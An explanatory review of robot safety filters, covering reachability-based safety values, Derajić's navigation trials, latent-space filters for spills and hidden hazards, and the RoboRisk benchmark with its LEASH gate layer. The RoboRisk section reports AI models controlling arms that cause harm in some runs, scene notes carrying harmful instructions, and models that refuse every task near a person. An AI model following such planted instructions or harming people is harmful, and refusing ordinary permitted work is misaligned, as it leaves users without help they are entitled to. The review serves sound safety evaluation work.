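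In *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026) describe how too much uncertainty in a prediction can make a planner miss a danger. Suppose a robot hits a pedestrian if it enters the square metre centred on them. If the prediction of the pedestrian's position has a standard deviation of 0.5 m in each direction, driving to the most likely spot carries a 47 per cent risk. With a standard deviation of 2 m, the calculated risk is 4 per cent, and a planner with a 5 per cent limit will drive straight there. Serfling and colleagues call this probability dilution. When the excess uncertainty is moderate, the robot instead freezes because every path looks too risky.

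When probabilities are calibrated, the threshold for stopping depends on how bad a collision is compared with a needless stop. If a collision is 1,000 times as bad, and stopping reliably prevents it, the robot should stop whenever the risk exceeds about 1 in 1,000. False alarms can still overwhelm the operator. A monitor that makes 72,000 decisions an hour and wrongly raises the alarm in one safe state out of 1,000 produces about 72 false alarms an hour. If real danger arises once in ten hours, there are about 720 false alarms for each real danger.

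## Trials on physical robots that must not collide or fall

A robot in an unfamiliar building has to compute its safety value from its own sensor readings many times a second. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) trained networks on Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) solutions to do this and ran them on a delivery robot among static obstacles and pedestrians. His doctoral dissertation at the Technische Universität Berlin develops five methods. Two plan the robot's motion, one among static obstacles and one among moving ones. Two are safety filters for the same settings, and the fifth produces training data without a grid.

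### From a sensor view to a safety value

For static obstacles, a program uses the robot's lidar to map the surrounding 6 m by 6 m in cells of 6 cm. It then computes the signed distance from each cell to the nearest obstacle, which is negative inside an obstacle. This distance is the present margin g(x). The safety value can never exceed it, because the path ahead includes the present. It therefore has the form

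V(x) = g(x) − r(x), with r(x) ≥ 0

For the braking robot, g is the gap to the wall and r is the stopping distance, which is 1 m at 2 m/s. In all but his earliest method, Derajić computes g directly and trains a network to predict only r. The network's last layer can't output a negative number. Jang and Xiao's cautious network has the same structure.

If the network fails completely and outputs zero everywhere, a position 10 cm inside a wall still gets a value of −0.1 m. No network output could make that value positive, so known obstacles always stay out of the safe set. But with the same zero output, a robot 50 cm from the wall and moving at 2 m/s would get +0.5 m instead of −0.5 m, a false-safe error. The guarantee is therefore no stronger than that of a plain distance check, and whether the robot brakes in time depends on how well the network has learned r.

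The design also makes learning easier because the network doesn't have to reproduce the obstacles' shapes. In Derajić's comparison for moving obstacles, networks that learned only r needed about 10 rounds of training to match the accuracy that direct prediction reached after about 50.

Derajić uses two networks to save time. For static obstacles, a large network with about 4.8 million parameters processes the map once and outputs the roughly 3,600 weights of a small one, which the controller can query many times. The large network takes 2 ms, while his grid solver takes about a second for a robot with three state variables. Weekly and Bayen's faster solver may make the networks unnecessary for such a simple robot. The case for them is stronger with five state variables, the most that Derajić's grid solver handled.

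### How the value enters a controller

The two planners use *model predictive control* (MPC), which plans at most a few seconds ahead, carries out the first command and then plans again. A simple version requires only that every planned position be clear of obstacles. In the first trials, the delivery robot drove at a constant speed, 0.5 m/s in the planner's model, and could turn at most 0.25 radians per second. This gave its tightest circle a radius of 2 m, so it had to start turning 2 m before a long wall. A one-second plan covers only 0.5 m, so it can end well clear of a wall that the robot can no longer avoid. Derajić also requires the safety value at the end of the plan to be zero or more.

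The safety filters instead adjust the commands of an existing controller. At each moment, they make the smallest change that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where h is the learned safety value and γ is a constant. With γ = 2.6 per second, which Derajić used in simulation, a value of 0.5 m may fall by at most 1.3 m/s and a value of 0.1 m by at most 0.26 m/s. At zero, it may not fall at all. If a robot drives straight at a wall at 1 m/s, the filter starts to correct its course when the value reaches 0.38 m.

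When no available command satisfies the condition, Derajić's program allows a violation so the robot still gets a command, but the mathematical guarantee no longer applies.

### Trials with static obstacles

Derajić set up ten arrangements of obstacles between the robot and its goal. Each planner attempted every arrangement once per planning horizon. The network had trained only on data from a simulated warehouse. The table gives the number of successful runs out of ten.

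| Planner | 0.5 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance check at every step | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Distance check with a limit on how fast the distance may shrink | 0 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Distance check with the learned value at the end | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

With horizons of up to a second, the difference is far too large to be due to chance, but at three seconds it is only one or two runs. The learned value mainly replaces a long planning horizon, and one was practical here because even the three-second plans took less than 8 ms to compute. These trials used the earliest method, whose network predicts the safety value directly, so they did not test the residual design.

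The filter trials did test that design. They used ten random arrangements, one-second plans and a network trained for a speed of 1 m/s.

| Controller | Successful runs out of ten |
|---|---|
| Distance check | 2 |
| Distance check with a limit on how fast the distance may shrink | 4 |
| Learned value at the end of the plan | 7 |
| Distance check and filter, direct prediction | 10 |
| Distance check and filter, residual design | 10 |

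The worst planner never failed once a filter was added. One likely reason is that the filter checked the robot's current state 200 times a second, while the planners ran 20 times a second. The residual design made no difference in these ten runs. In 200 runs with a simulated quadrotor, the filter succeeded 91.5 per cent of the time with the residual design and 90.5 per cent without it.

Derajić plots the learned values for only one arrangement. They sometimes dipped slightly below zero, which means the robot was outside the safe set by the filter's measure. The robot hit nothing, which Derajić attributes to the extra margin the program adds around every obstacle and to the filter's quick recovery.

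Derajić also flew a small Crazyflie quadrotor with only four laser range sensors. It built its map by spinning in flight, and a computer on the ground did the calculations. The quadrotor avoided the obstacles, but he presents this as a demonstration and gives no success rate.

### Trials with pedestrians

When obstacles move, the safety value depends on where they will be at the end of the plan. Derajić's planner assumes that each pedestrian keeps the same speed and direction. It gives the network two predicted maps of signed distances, 0.4 s apart, so that the network can infer the pedestrians' velocities. This version uses the residual design, so a plan can never end where a pedestrian is predicted to be.

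The delivery robot, now limited to 0.5 m/s, had to follow a straight path while pedestrians moving faster than the robot crossed that path. It detected and tracked them with its own sensors and did all calculations on board. Each planner had ten trials with a one-second horizon, five with one pedestrian and five with two. The velocity-obstacle planner in the table rules out any velocity that would lead to a collision if the pedestrian kept the same speed and direction.

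| Planner | Successful runs | Largest sideways deviation, average | Travel time, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance check | 4 of 10 | 0.08 m | 13.0 s |
| Distance check with a limit on how fast the distance may shrink | 7 of 10 | 0.36 m | 14.0 s |
| Velocity obstacles | 7 of 10 | 0.53 m | 14.7 s |
| Learned value at the end of the plan | 10 of 10 | 0.10 m | 12.8 s |

The planner with the learned value stayed safe without taking long detours. In one recorded encounter, it slowed down, let the pedestrian pass and stayed within a few centimetres of the path.

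The same method did worse in simulation, where six obstacles moved at 1 m/s and turned back at the edges of a corridor. It completed 76 of 100 runs with a half-second horizon and 82 with a three-second one, still more than any other planner. The simulation was harder than the physical trials, so the rates aren't directly comparable. But even a planner that succeeds 80 per cent of the time has an 11 per cent chance of completing ten runs in a row.

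### What a few dozen runs can establish

Ten runs without a failure are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 26 per cent. With 36 runs the limit is 8 per cent, and lowering it below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs. A delivery robot that meets 100 pedestrians a day and hits one in a hundred would average one collision a day, which no operator would accept. Yet it would have a 90 per cent chance of passing ten trials and a 70 per cent chance of passing 36.

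Small trials are better at comparing methods, provided the difference is large. If the learned planner and the distance check were equally good among pedestrians, there would be about a 0.5 per cent chance that all six failures were the distance check's. For the planners that failed three times each, that chance is about 11 per cent, so the learned planner's lead over them could be luck. Derajić warns that the percentages from ten trials are very uncertain.

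As with Lin and Bansal's test, the limits of 26 and 8 per cent hold only if the trials are a random sample of what the robot will meet in service. Ten obstacle courses arranged in one hall are not such a sample. More runs there would narrow the statistical uncertainty but would not show how the robot copes with a glass door or a ramp.

A few dozen runs can still show that the whole system works together, from the sensors to the motors, and expose common faults. If a fault causes a failure in one run out of ten, 36 runs have a 98 per cent chance of revealing it.

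### More obstacles and more state variables

The planner for moving obstacles needed 40,000 training examples, each with its own HJ solution, which took about 20 hours on two graphics processors. Derajić's filter for moving obstacles needs only one solution because it describes a pedestrian's position relative to the robot, so the collision region is the same wherever the two meet. The HJ calculation now treats the pedestrian as the worst-case opponent, who may turn at any rate up to a fixed limit. A single small network learns the resulting safety value and scores each pedestrian separately.

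The filter then combines the scores h₁ to h_m into one:

h = −(1/β) ln(exp(−βh₁) + … + exp(−βh_m))

This is a smooth version of the minimum, and the constant β sets how closely it follows the lowest score. The result never exceeds the lowest score, so combining the scores adds some caution. With β = 10 per metre, for example, two pedestrians with scores of +0.05 m each give a combined score of −0.02 m.

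Derajić acknowledges that the separate scores can still be too optimistic, as they were for the drone flying into a corner, because the robot may be able to avoid either of two pedestrians but not both. He ran the filter on the delivery robot among pedestrians and on a quadrotor among other drones.

The methods described so far depend on a grid solver, which limits them to simple robot models. Derajić's fifth method replaces the solver with a tree search and handles up to 13 state variables. Like Feng and colleagues' method, it considers only the extreme settings of each control (16 combinations for four controls), and it requires a robot whose motion depends linearly on the controls.

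1. From a sampled state, simulate a short step with each extreme combination.
2. Repeat this from the resulting states, up to a chosen depth.
3. For each branch of the tree, record the smallest margin along the way.
4. Take the branch with the largest of these margins and use that number as the state's safety value.

The network learns from these numbers and from a penalty wherever its output violates the HJ equation. The search needs no grid, but its tree also grows quickly. With 16 combinations at each step, the tree has about a million branches after five steps and about a trillion after ten, so the search has to leave some out.

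A search that misses the best manoeuvre makes the state look more dangerous than it is. Stopping the search too early makes the state look safer, because a collision just beyond the last step goes unnoticed. Checking the margin only at the end of each step can also hide a collision that happens during the step.

The 13-variable version learns one fixed safety function and takes no sensor view as input. To combine the two, Derajić would have to run the search separately for every training map. His static filters were trained on 16,000 to 20,000 maps.

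### Legged robots

A four-legged robot can fail by falling, even if it hits nothing. *MAGICS* and *Winning a Won Game* describe the robot's state with 36 variables, including the position, tilt and speed of its body and the angle and speed of each of its 12 joints. No grid can cover that many variables, so there is no exact solution to check a network against. Both methods use reinforcement learning to train one policy to keep the robot safe and an opposing policy to choose the disturbances most likely to make it fail, while a critic learns the resulting safety value.

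*MAGICS* (2024) reports a hardware test on a Unitree Go2. A person tugged at the robot to pull it over, and the filter took over from the normal controller when necessary. The robot stayed up for the full 25 seconds, under forces that peaked above 120 N, roughly the weight of a 12 kg load. The paper concludes that the method is more robust than ISAACS, the earlier method used for comparison. But a person can't pull exactly the same way twice, so a single pair of tests would be weak evidence for ranking the two methods.

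The training also has a theoretical limit. According to *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which uses MAGICS for a game with 62 observed quantities and 12 controls, the method converges to a local solution, where neither the robot's policy nor the opponent's can improve through small changes. A very different kind of disturbance could still bring the robot down.

*Winning a Won Game* (2026) sets a harder task, in which a Go2 has to jump across a 25 cm gap, land safely and stay safe afterwards. The margin is the smallest of three normalised quantities, based on the body's height above the ground, its tilt, and the force of any contact other than through the feet. In simulation, the opponent could also push the body in any direction with up to 30 N, partly to prepare the robot for differences between the simulator and the real world.

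One of the two baselines required the robot to reach the far side without failing but set no condition on what happened next. With this baseline, the robot often got across and then failed on landing or while regaining its balance. The new filter checks before the jump whether the robot can still land safely and reach a safe state afterwards. The paper reports a significantly higher success rate with it than with either baseline.

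*One Filter to Deploy Them All* (2024) addresses collisions rather than falls. It combines one filter with several walking controllers on a Unitree Go1, among obstacles and on terrain new to the filter. The evidence for humanoids is more limited, because Chen and colleagues' network only scored recordings of a physical robot and did not control it.

### Limited view and blind corners

The baseline on the far side of the gap stopped checking too early, which is an old mistake. *A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (Fraichard, 2007) describes it using the concept of an *inevitable collision state*, from which every possible future path ends in a collision. To avoid such states, a robot has to consider its own dynamics and the future movements of other objects over an unlimited time horizon. If all obstacles are static, a horizon as long as the robot's stopping time is enough.

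Fraichard illustrates the second requirement with a robot on a line and an object coming towards it. If the robot drives at speed v, the object approaches at speed v_b and the robot can brake or accelerate at a, then to avoid a collision it needs a gap of

(v + v_b)² / (2a)

A robot that moves at 2 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² must start braking at least 1 m from a wall, or 2.25 m from a person who walks towards it at 1 m/s. Because the person keeps coming, the robot must then reverse at 1 m/s and keep reversing, which is impossible if there is a wall behind it.

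Roboticists therefore often settle for a weaker guarantee, that the robot will be at rest if anything hits it. In the example, this takes a gap of 2 m, because the robot travels 1 m while braking and the person walks 1 m during that second. The guarantee holds even with a wall behind the robot. It relies on the person to avoid contact, which is reasonable to expect of a slow pedestrian but not of a cyclist or somebody looking at a phone.

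A blind corner reduces the gap that the robot can rely on, so it has to slow down before it detects anyone. If somebody could step out 1 m ahead and walk towards the robot at 1 m/s, the robot must drive no faster than 1.24 m/s to be stationary on contact.

Derajić's networks score only the obstacles on the map, so he has to assume that new ones appear at its edge, 3 m from the robot. At 1 m/s, with 20 map updates a second, the robot moves 5 cm between updates, so a new obstacle is at least 2.95 m away when it first appears. The robot needs about 2 m to turn away from a flat wall, which leaves about 1 m to spare. Turning away from an inner corner between two shelves takes more room and could use up that margin.

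An obstacle that comes into view from behind a shelf can be much closer than 2.95 m. Derajić excludes such cases from the filter's assumptions and notes that a local planner may have no safe option left when they occur. A better network wouldn't help, because its input doesn't include the obstacle while it is hidden.

### Delay and errors in position, speed and the robot model

The safety value is also only as accurate as the state estimate and model used to compute it. The table gives worked examples of the distance the braking robot needs to stop from a measured speed of 2 m/s, first with perfect information and then with plausible errors.

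| Error | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 m |
| The wall is 10 cm closer than the robot's position estimate implies | 1.10 m |
| The true speed is 2.1 m/s | 1.10 m |
| The brakes deliver 1.5 m/s² instead of 2 m/s² | 1.33 m |
| The brakes respond 0.2 s late | 1.40 m |
| All four together | 1.99 m |

Delay is the largest single item, because the robot covers 40 cm at full speed during the 0.2 s delay. A filter that ignores the delay would calculate that a 1.3 m gap leaves 30 cm to spare, but the robot would hit the wall at 0.63 m/s. An approaching pedestrian would walk another 20 cm during the delay.

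Faster computation removes only part of the delay. Derajić's ground-robot filter ran at 200 Hz, but in simulation its map updated only 20 times a second, so the map it used could be up to 50 ms old. On the Crazyflie, the map updated ten times a second. A program can compensate for a constant delay by predicting where the robot will be when its command takes effect, but it can't predict an obstacle the sensors haven't detected yet.

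The delivery robot provides better evidence about position error than most trials because it located itself with its own lidar. Tonkens and colleagues and Feng and colleagues both used motion capture. But the delivery robot was slow, and at 0.5 m/s it would travel only 10 cm during a 0.2 s delay, which a modest margin around each obstacle can allow for.

The planner for pedestrians also used a robot model that can stop instantly, which a real robot can't do. For another model of a wheeled robot, Derajić assumes a maximum braking rate of 0.25 m/s², at which stopping from 0.5 m/s takes 50 cm. He doesn't test how much the instant-stop simplification matters, though ten successes suggest that the delivery robot brakes harder than that or that the obstacle margins compensated for its stopping distance.

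Training against a worst-case disturbance, as in the Go2 experiments, is one way to allow for model error, but the disturbance has to include the right kinds of error. Pushes of up to 30 N prepare a robot for many small differences from the simulator, but they may not prepare it for a motor that overheats or a foot that slips on a wet floor.

### People who move unpredictably

Derajić's planner predicts that pedestrians will keep walking in a straight line. If somebody walking at 1.2 m/s gradually turns at 0.35 radians per second, the prediction is off by 21 cm after one second. If the person instead turns round instantly, it is off by 2.4 m. The planner updates its predictions 20 times a second, which soon corrects such errors, but by then the robot may already be unable to avoid a collision. The obstacles in the simulation also reversed instantly, which may explain some of the planner's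 failures there.

The filter for moving obstacles drops the assumption that they move in straight lines and allows any turning rate up to 0.35 radians per second and speeds up to 1.2 m/s. At that rate, turning around takes nine seconds. People can do it in about one, so the filter's "worst case" doesn't cover a person turning around at an ordinary speed. Derajić suggests setting such limits from recordings so that they cover most of what people do. Wider limits would make the robot safer but also make it stop or swerve for people who pose no danger.

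People can also make a robot look safer than it is. Fraichard examined museum-guide robots and an automated wheelchair that had worked in crowds without noticeable collision problems, and found that all of them violated at least one of his requirements. The museum guides Rhino, Minerva and Robox, for example, treated moving visitors as stationary. He conjectures, and admits this is provocative, that there were no collisions only because people got out of the way, and that the robots might have hit somebody in a crowd of blind people.

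A trial with pedestrians therefore needs a comparison that shows how much of the avoiding the pedestrians did. In Derajić's trials, the comparison was the robot with the simple distance check. It collided in six of its ten runs, so the pedestrians can't have been stepping aside reliably.

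## Trials with hazards that position and speed do not describe

In the grid world, someone marks the failure cells before the robot moves. Derajić's delivery robot could compute its own failure set from a laser map, because a collision can be defined by distance. A spill is harder to define. To mark the states in which sweets fall out of an open bag, an engineer would need the position of every sweet, the shape of the bag and a formula for which combinations count as a spill. Predicting the spill would also require equations for how a soft bag folds when a gripper pulls on it.

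For other hazards, the usual state variables, such as position and speed, are not enough to identify the danger. A hot pan and a cold one can have the same position and speed. A box of glasses can move the same way as a box of books, but the glasses can break if someone drops the box. A child two metres from a staircase may be in danger alone but safe with an adult alongside, so no distance threshold can separate the two cases.

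Some dangers also depend on what the robot is about to do, as Sima, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety*. A dusty plate is harmless until the robot puts food on it, and a fragile object on a worktop is safe until the robot wipes the surface. Neither state is a failure by itself, but a rule can mark the combination of state and intended action. The paper's program checks such rules, each of which gives a yes or no rather than a probability. The rules apply to new objects if the program tags them correctly, for example as flammable or as a heat source. People still have to supply the safety principles from which the program derives the rules.

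### Computing the safety value in a latent state

Most people can recognise a spill in a photograph, even if they can't define one. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, build a safety filter on this ability. For a robot arm that has to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any, they proceed as follows:

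1. Record camera images and arm movements. They collected 1,300 sequences: 1,000 with random movements, 150 in which the arm picked up the bag safely and 150 in which it spilled sweets.
2. Train a world model on the recordings. An encoder, in this case an existing image network called DINOv2, turns the images into a latent state. A second network learns to predict the next latent state from recent ones and the arm's action.
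3. Label the images that show a spill, and train a classifier to give safe latent states a positive score and failures a negative one.
4. Compute the safety value within the world model, using Fisac and colleagues' discounted equation with the classifier's score as the present margin. The trial and error takes place in predicted sequences, so it spills no more sweets.
5. Before each movement, predict the latent state that would follow. If its safety value is above 0.3, let the arm carry out the movement. Otherwise, hand control to a policy trained to keep the value as high as possible.

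The arm's latent state has 98,304 numbers, far too many for a grid. The safety value also no longer has a physical unit, whereas for the braking robot a value of 0.3 meant 30 cm to spare. The classifier is trained only to score safe images above a fixed positive number and failures below its negative, so a score of 0.6 doesn't mean that a spill is twice as far off as at 0.3. In theory the filter should take over at zero, and the higher threshold allows for errors and delay.

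If the world model predicts several possible next states, the equation averages their values, so the value isn't always a worst case. Nakamura and colleagues note that a designer could use the worst of several samples instead.

### Trials in simulation and on the arm

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car with three state variables, for which a grid solution gave the exact answer. The car had to steer around an obstacle, and the filter received only an image and the car's heading. The filter wrongly labelled as safe 1.4 per cent of the states from which the car could not avoid the obstacle. A network trained in the same way on the car's true position mislabelled 5 per cent of these states but raised fewer false alarms. The image-based policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 states in which this was still possible, and the other network did so from 246.

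When the recordings contained no right turns, the filter was too cautious and labelled states as unsafe if only a right turn could have saved the car. Recordings without failures are more dangerous, because the filter can protect only against outcomes that the world model can predict. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the training data must therefore include some real failures.

In a second simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling either. The arm could touch and tilt the red blocks, so a distance check would not have worked. In one recorded failure, the safety value turned negative at step 14, as the blocks began to tip, and the classifier detected the fallen blocks at step 28. The table compares the filter with SQRL, a safety critic that uses the same latent state. Each row covers 50 runs.

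| Controller | Lifted the block safely | Toppled a red block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter toppled blocks in four fewer runs than SQRL did at the 0.1 threshold, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its advantage over the stricter SQRL setting is much clearer, because that setting prevented about as many failures but left the arm stuck in most runs. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that their filter is less sensitive to its settings, although this comparison includes the filter at only one threshold.

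On the physical arm, they tested the filter with a controller that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end. It learned this from human operators, who demonstrated the lift while a hidden seal kept the sweets inside. With the seal removed, the controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. If the filter had no effect, a difference that large would arise about 3 per cent of the time. The spills were also smaller with the filter. Three of the four involved a single sweet, and the worst emptied 24 per cent of the bag, whereas the unfiltered controller often lost about 85 per cent. A better controller spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

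The filter also prevented spills when the Skittles bag was green or purple and when the tablecloth was black, none of which appeared in its training data. It failed with bags of M&M's, which are stiffer and differ in weight. With one of these bags, it began to intervene before the spill, but too late to prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar objects, but the world model had never learned how a stiffer bag moves.

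### Hazards the camera does not show

Each new kind of failure requires new labels and a new safety value. *AnySafe* (2025) removes this step by letting the user supply an image of the situation to avoid. Any latent state whose similarity to the image exceeds a calibrated threshold then counts as a failure. The user can therefore specify a failure set with a photograph, but a photograph of a hot pan may match a cold pan equally well.

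*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) develops a smoother version of the latent filter and states the underlying assumption that the observation alone must reveal whether a failure has occurred. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested cases where this assumption does not hold.

In the first task, an arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. With a filter trained on ordinary camera images, the arm failed to do this in 17 of 20 trials. With a filter that also had an infrared camera, it succeeded in all 20.

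Kim and colleagues measure how much a sensor reveals about safety by the share of uncertainty it removes:

I(Y; X) / H(Y) = 1 − H(Y | X) / H(Y)

Here Y is the label "safe" or "unsafe" and X is the sensor's image or reading. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before X is known, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The score ranges from 0, for a sensor that gives no information about the label, to 1, for a sensor that removes all uncertainty about it. For the wax, the ordinary camera scored 0.22 and the infrared camera 0.80. Plain accuracy showed little of this difference. A classifier using the ordinary camera was right 87 per cent of the time, but its accuracy fell to 63 per cent, not far above guessing, when Kim and colleagues gave safe and unsafe images equal weight.

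The camera-only world model also mispredicted the effect of the remedy, in one example predicting that lifting the pan would lead to overheating. If a filter predicts a bad outcome for every action, its predictions give little basis for choosing the right one.

In the second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera scored 0.96 here because a spill is easy to see once it has happened, but the camera can't show in advance whether the bottle is full. Before each movement, the world model simulated the next 16 steps, and the classifier turned the predicted states into failure probabilities. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only version assigned a failure probability below 0.2 to more than half of the movements that caused a spill. The version with a touch sensor in the gripper did so for only one such movement.

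Half of the training recordings used an empty bottle. If a certain tilt always spills a full bottle and never an empty one, a well-calibrated estimate from the camera alone is about 0.5. Readings below 0.2 are therefore too low, even for a robot that can't see inside the bottle. This may be because world models of this type predict a single future. When the training data contain both outcomes, the model may predict a blend of them, which the classifier may score as safe.

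Kim and colleagues found two partial remedies. For the wax, they used the infrared camera to train the world model, and the robot then worked with the ordinary camera alone. For the rice, they made the controller more cautious based on the measured errors in its failure predictions. Both remedies made the arm safer but also more conservative.

An encoder can also discard information about a hazard that the camera does show. If it gives two situations the same latent state, the filter must treat them alike. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) tests this by dividing latent states into cells. With a general-purpose world model, almost every safe movement shared a cell with a hazardous one. With a separate encoder trained only on safety labels, whose latent state has 20 numbers, fewer than half did. At the same rate of missed hazards, the filter using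 the separate encoder generally blocked about half as many safe actions. However, an encoder trained on labels for one hazard may discard information needed to detect another.

### Situations unlike the training data

The M&M's failure suggests a different safeguard, treating unfamiliar situations as dangerous. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) do this in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* by adding the world model's uncertainty to the latent state. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold set with conformal prediction, the state counts as a failure. The filter then steers away from states that lead to either unfamiliar situations or known failures. Seo and colleagues report that the filter worked in simulation and on a Franka arm.

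*When World Models Lie* (2026) adjusts its safety filter using the world model's actual prediction errors. After each movement, the program compares the predicted latent state with the one the encoder derives from the new camera image. The recent errors determine a range of plausible latent states, and the filter uses the lowest safety value in that range. The filter therefore becomes stricter when predictions go wrong and less strict when they improve. A bag that is stiffer than expected should make the filter stricter once the arm starts to lift it, though the first errors may come too late to prevent a spill.

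Neither safeguard is likely to help with the wax. If the latent state doesn't contain the temperature, the predicted and observed latent states can match perfectly while the pan overheats.

### One filter for several robot bodies

Recording failures for every robot is expensive, so a filter that worked on several would be valuable. But two arms can move their hands along the same path while their elbows move differently, and only one of them may hit something. *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) therefore describes a robot link by link. The latent state includes each link's position, its speed, and its direction and distance from nearby parts of the scene. The same network can then handle arms with different numbers of joints.

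The filter was tested in simulation on five two-armed robots, each doing five tasks with a drink carton in the way. Each round of training used four of the robots and left out a different one, and the filter was then tested on all five. The underlying planner ignored the carton.

| Measure | No filter | Filter, robots used in training | Filter, robot left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a collision | 64.1% | 39.8% | 49.8% |
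| Tasks completed | 32.2% | 23.7% | 29.4% |

The filter transferred to some extent to robots left out of its training, but they still collided in half of the runs. The collision rate fell from 66 to 44 per cent on the Aloha but rose from 52 to 56 per cent on the Piper. The Franka was the hardest test of transfer, because it has seven joints per arm and the other four robots have six. Its collision rate fell only from 66 to 60 per cent.

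The training may have contributed to the remaining collisions. With a discount factor of 0.9 and 25 decisions a second, the filter's average horizon was only about 0.4 s, and Fisac and colleagues' form of discounting overestimates how safe states are. Computation time is another obstacle to using the filter on a physical robot. One calculation took 73 ms, which a simulation can pause for, but a physical robot making 25 decisions a second has only 40 ms for each.

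These tests used an ordinary failure set, based on the distance to the carton. Tabbara and colleagues have not yet shown that a learned notion of a spill or an overheated pan would transfer between robots.

### Hazard labels from vision-language models

A latent filter needs recordings of each kind of failure. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, has already learned from its training data that knives cut and water ruins phones, so it might recognise a hazard without any examples from the robot.

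Sotomi, Kodi and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, start from a definition close to the Hazard Indicator. A state is hazardous if it has some probability of leading to a loss state, such as an accident, and the risk of loss is the probability that this happens within a limited time. But their system doesn't calculate this probability. One network captions the camera image and another marks its most relevant regions. A language model reads the caption and a summary of the marked regions, and answers with "hazardous", "conflict" or "clear" and a short description. A hazard missing from both the caption and the summary can't affect this answer. A fixed list then assigns responses, such as replanning the route or sounding a siren.

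Sotomi and colleagues report 114 correct answers in 125 trials, or 91 per cent. On a set of 196 images, the system was 82 per cent accurate, missing 15 of 97 hazards and raising false alarms in 20 of 99 harmless scenes. Many of the test hazards were large printed pictures that filled most of the robot's view, so a small spill in a cluttered corridor would probably be harder to recognise.

The answers took 6 s on average and up to 25 s. At its average speed of roughly 0.25 m/s, the robot would travel 1.5 m during an average delay and about 6 m during the longest. The answers may come soon enough to report a blocked corridor, but they come too late to prevent most collisions.

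### The RoboRisk benchmark

By late 2026, general-purpose AI models could control robot arms directly, so researchers could test whether the models would act on what they know about hazards. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao et al., 2026) introduced RoboRisk, a benchmark for this with 92 simulated tasks and 13 for a physical arm. Some instructions are harmful in themselves, such as putting a phone in a bowl of water. Others are harmless but have a dangerous shortcut, such as carrying a drink over a laptop. In the remaining tasks, a hand or a pet suddenly appears in the target container, a note in the scene contains a harmful instruction, or the robot has to remember an allergy or a recently heated pan.

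Zhu and colleagues wrote programs to detect harm in the simulations, but nobody could define every possible hazard in advance, so a human reviewer decided each case, with the programs' output only as a reference. "Harm" included situations that would probably have caused damage, such as moving a knife over somebody's hand, so the harm rate counts more than actual accidents.

They also tested LEASH, a safety layer with three checkpoints called gates. One checks the instruction, another checks each proposed action, and the third runs just before the gripper opens or a container pours. At each gate, a fast AI model called Jev takes the camera images and returns a safety score between 0 and 1, without an explanation. The gates and the model controlling the arm use the same 13 written safety rules.

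| Model controlling the arm | Harm in simulation, alone | Harm in simulation, with LEASH | Harm on the physical arm, alone | Harm on the physical arm, with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | not tested | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
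| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | not tested | not tested | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

Thirteen runs without harm are compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 21 per cent. The four models with no harm under LEASH also failed to complete the same two tasks, moving a cleaver around a mannequin's hand and placing a knife close to one. In most of these runs, they didn't attempt the movement. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the hand with a phone or a power strip, the same models started work at once. Refusing every task near people avoids harm, but it would also make a robot much less useful in a kitchen.

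The experiments don't show how much the gates contributed, because the models working alone had neither the gates nor the written safety rules. In simulation, the instruction gate blocked only about half of the harmful goals. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused the rest, so the rules may account for much of the improvement.

Zhu and colleagues report an accuracy of 98 to 100 per cent for the other two gates. This figure covers only approved actions, because a blocked action never runs and so has no result to observe. If the controlling model proposes only one harmful action in a thousand, a gate that approves everything is 99.9 per cent accurate by this measure. With the weaker GPT-6 Luna in control, between 25 and 33 unsafe actions passed the action gate.

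### What the learned scores mean

Of the scores described here, the failure probability in Kim and colleagues' rice experiment comes closest to the Hazard Indicator. It is the probability of failure for a known sequence of movements over a horizon of 16 steps. But because the camera doesn't show whether a bottle is full, the correct value depends on the proportion of bottles that are. A tilt with a hazard of 0.5 in the training data would have a hazard of 0.9 in a kitchen where nine bottles in ten are full. This problem doesn't arise in the grid world, because the cell contains everything that affects the outcome.

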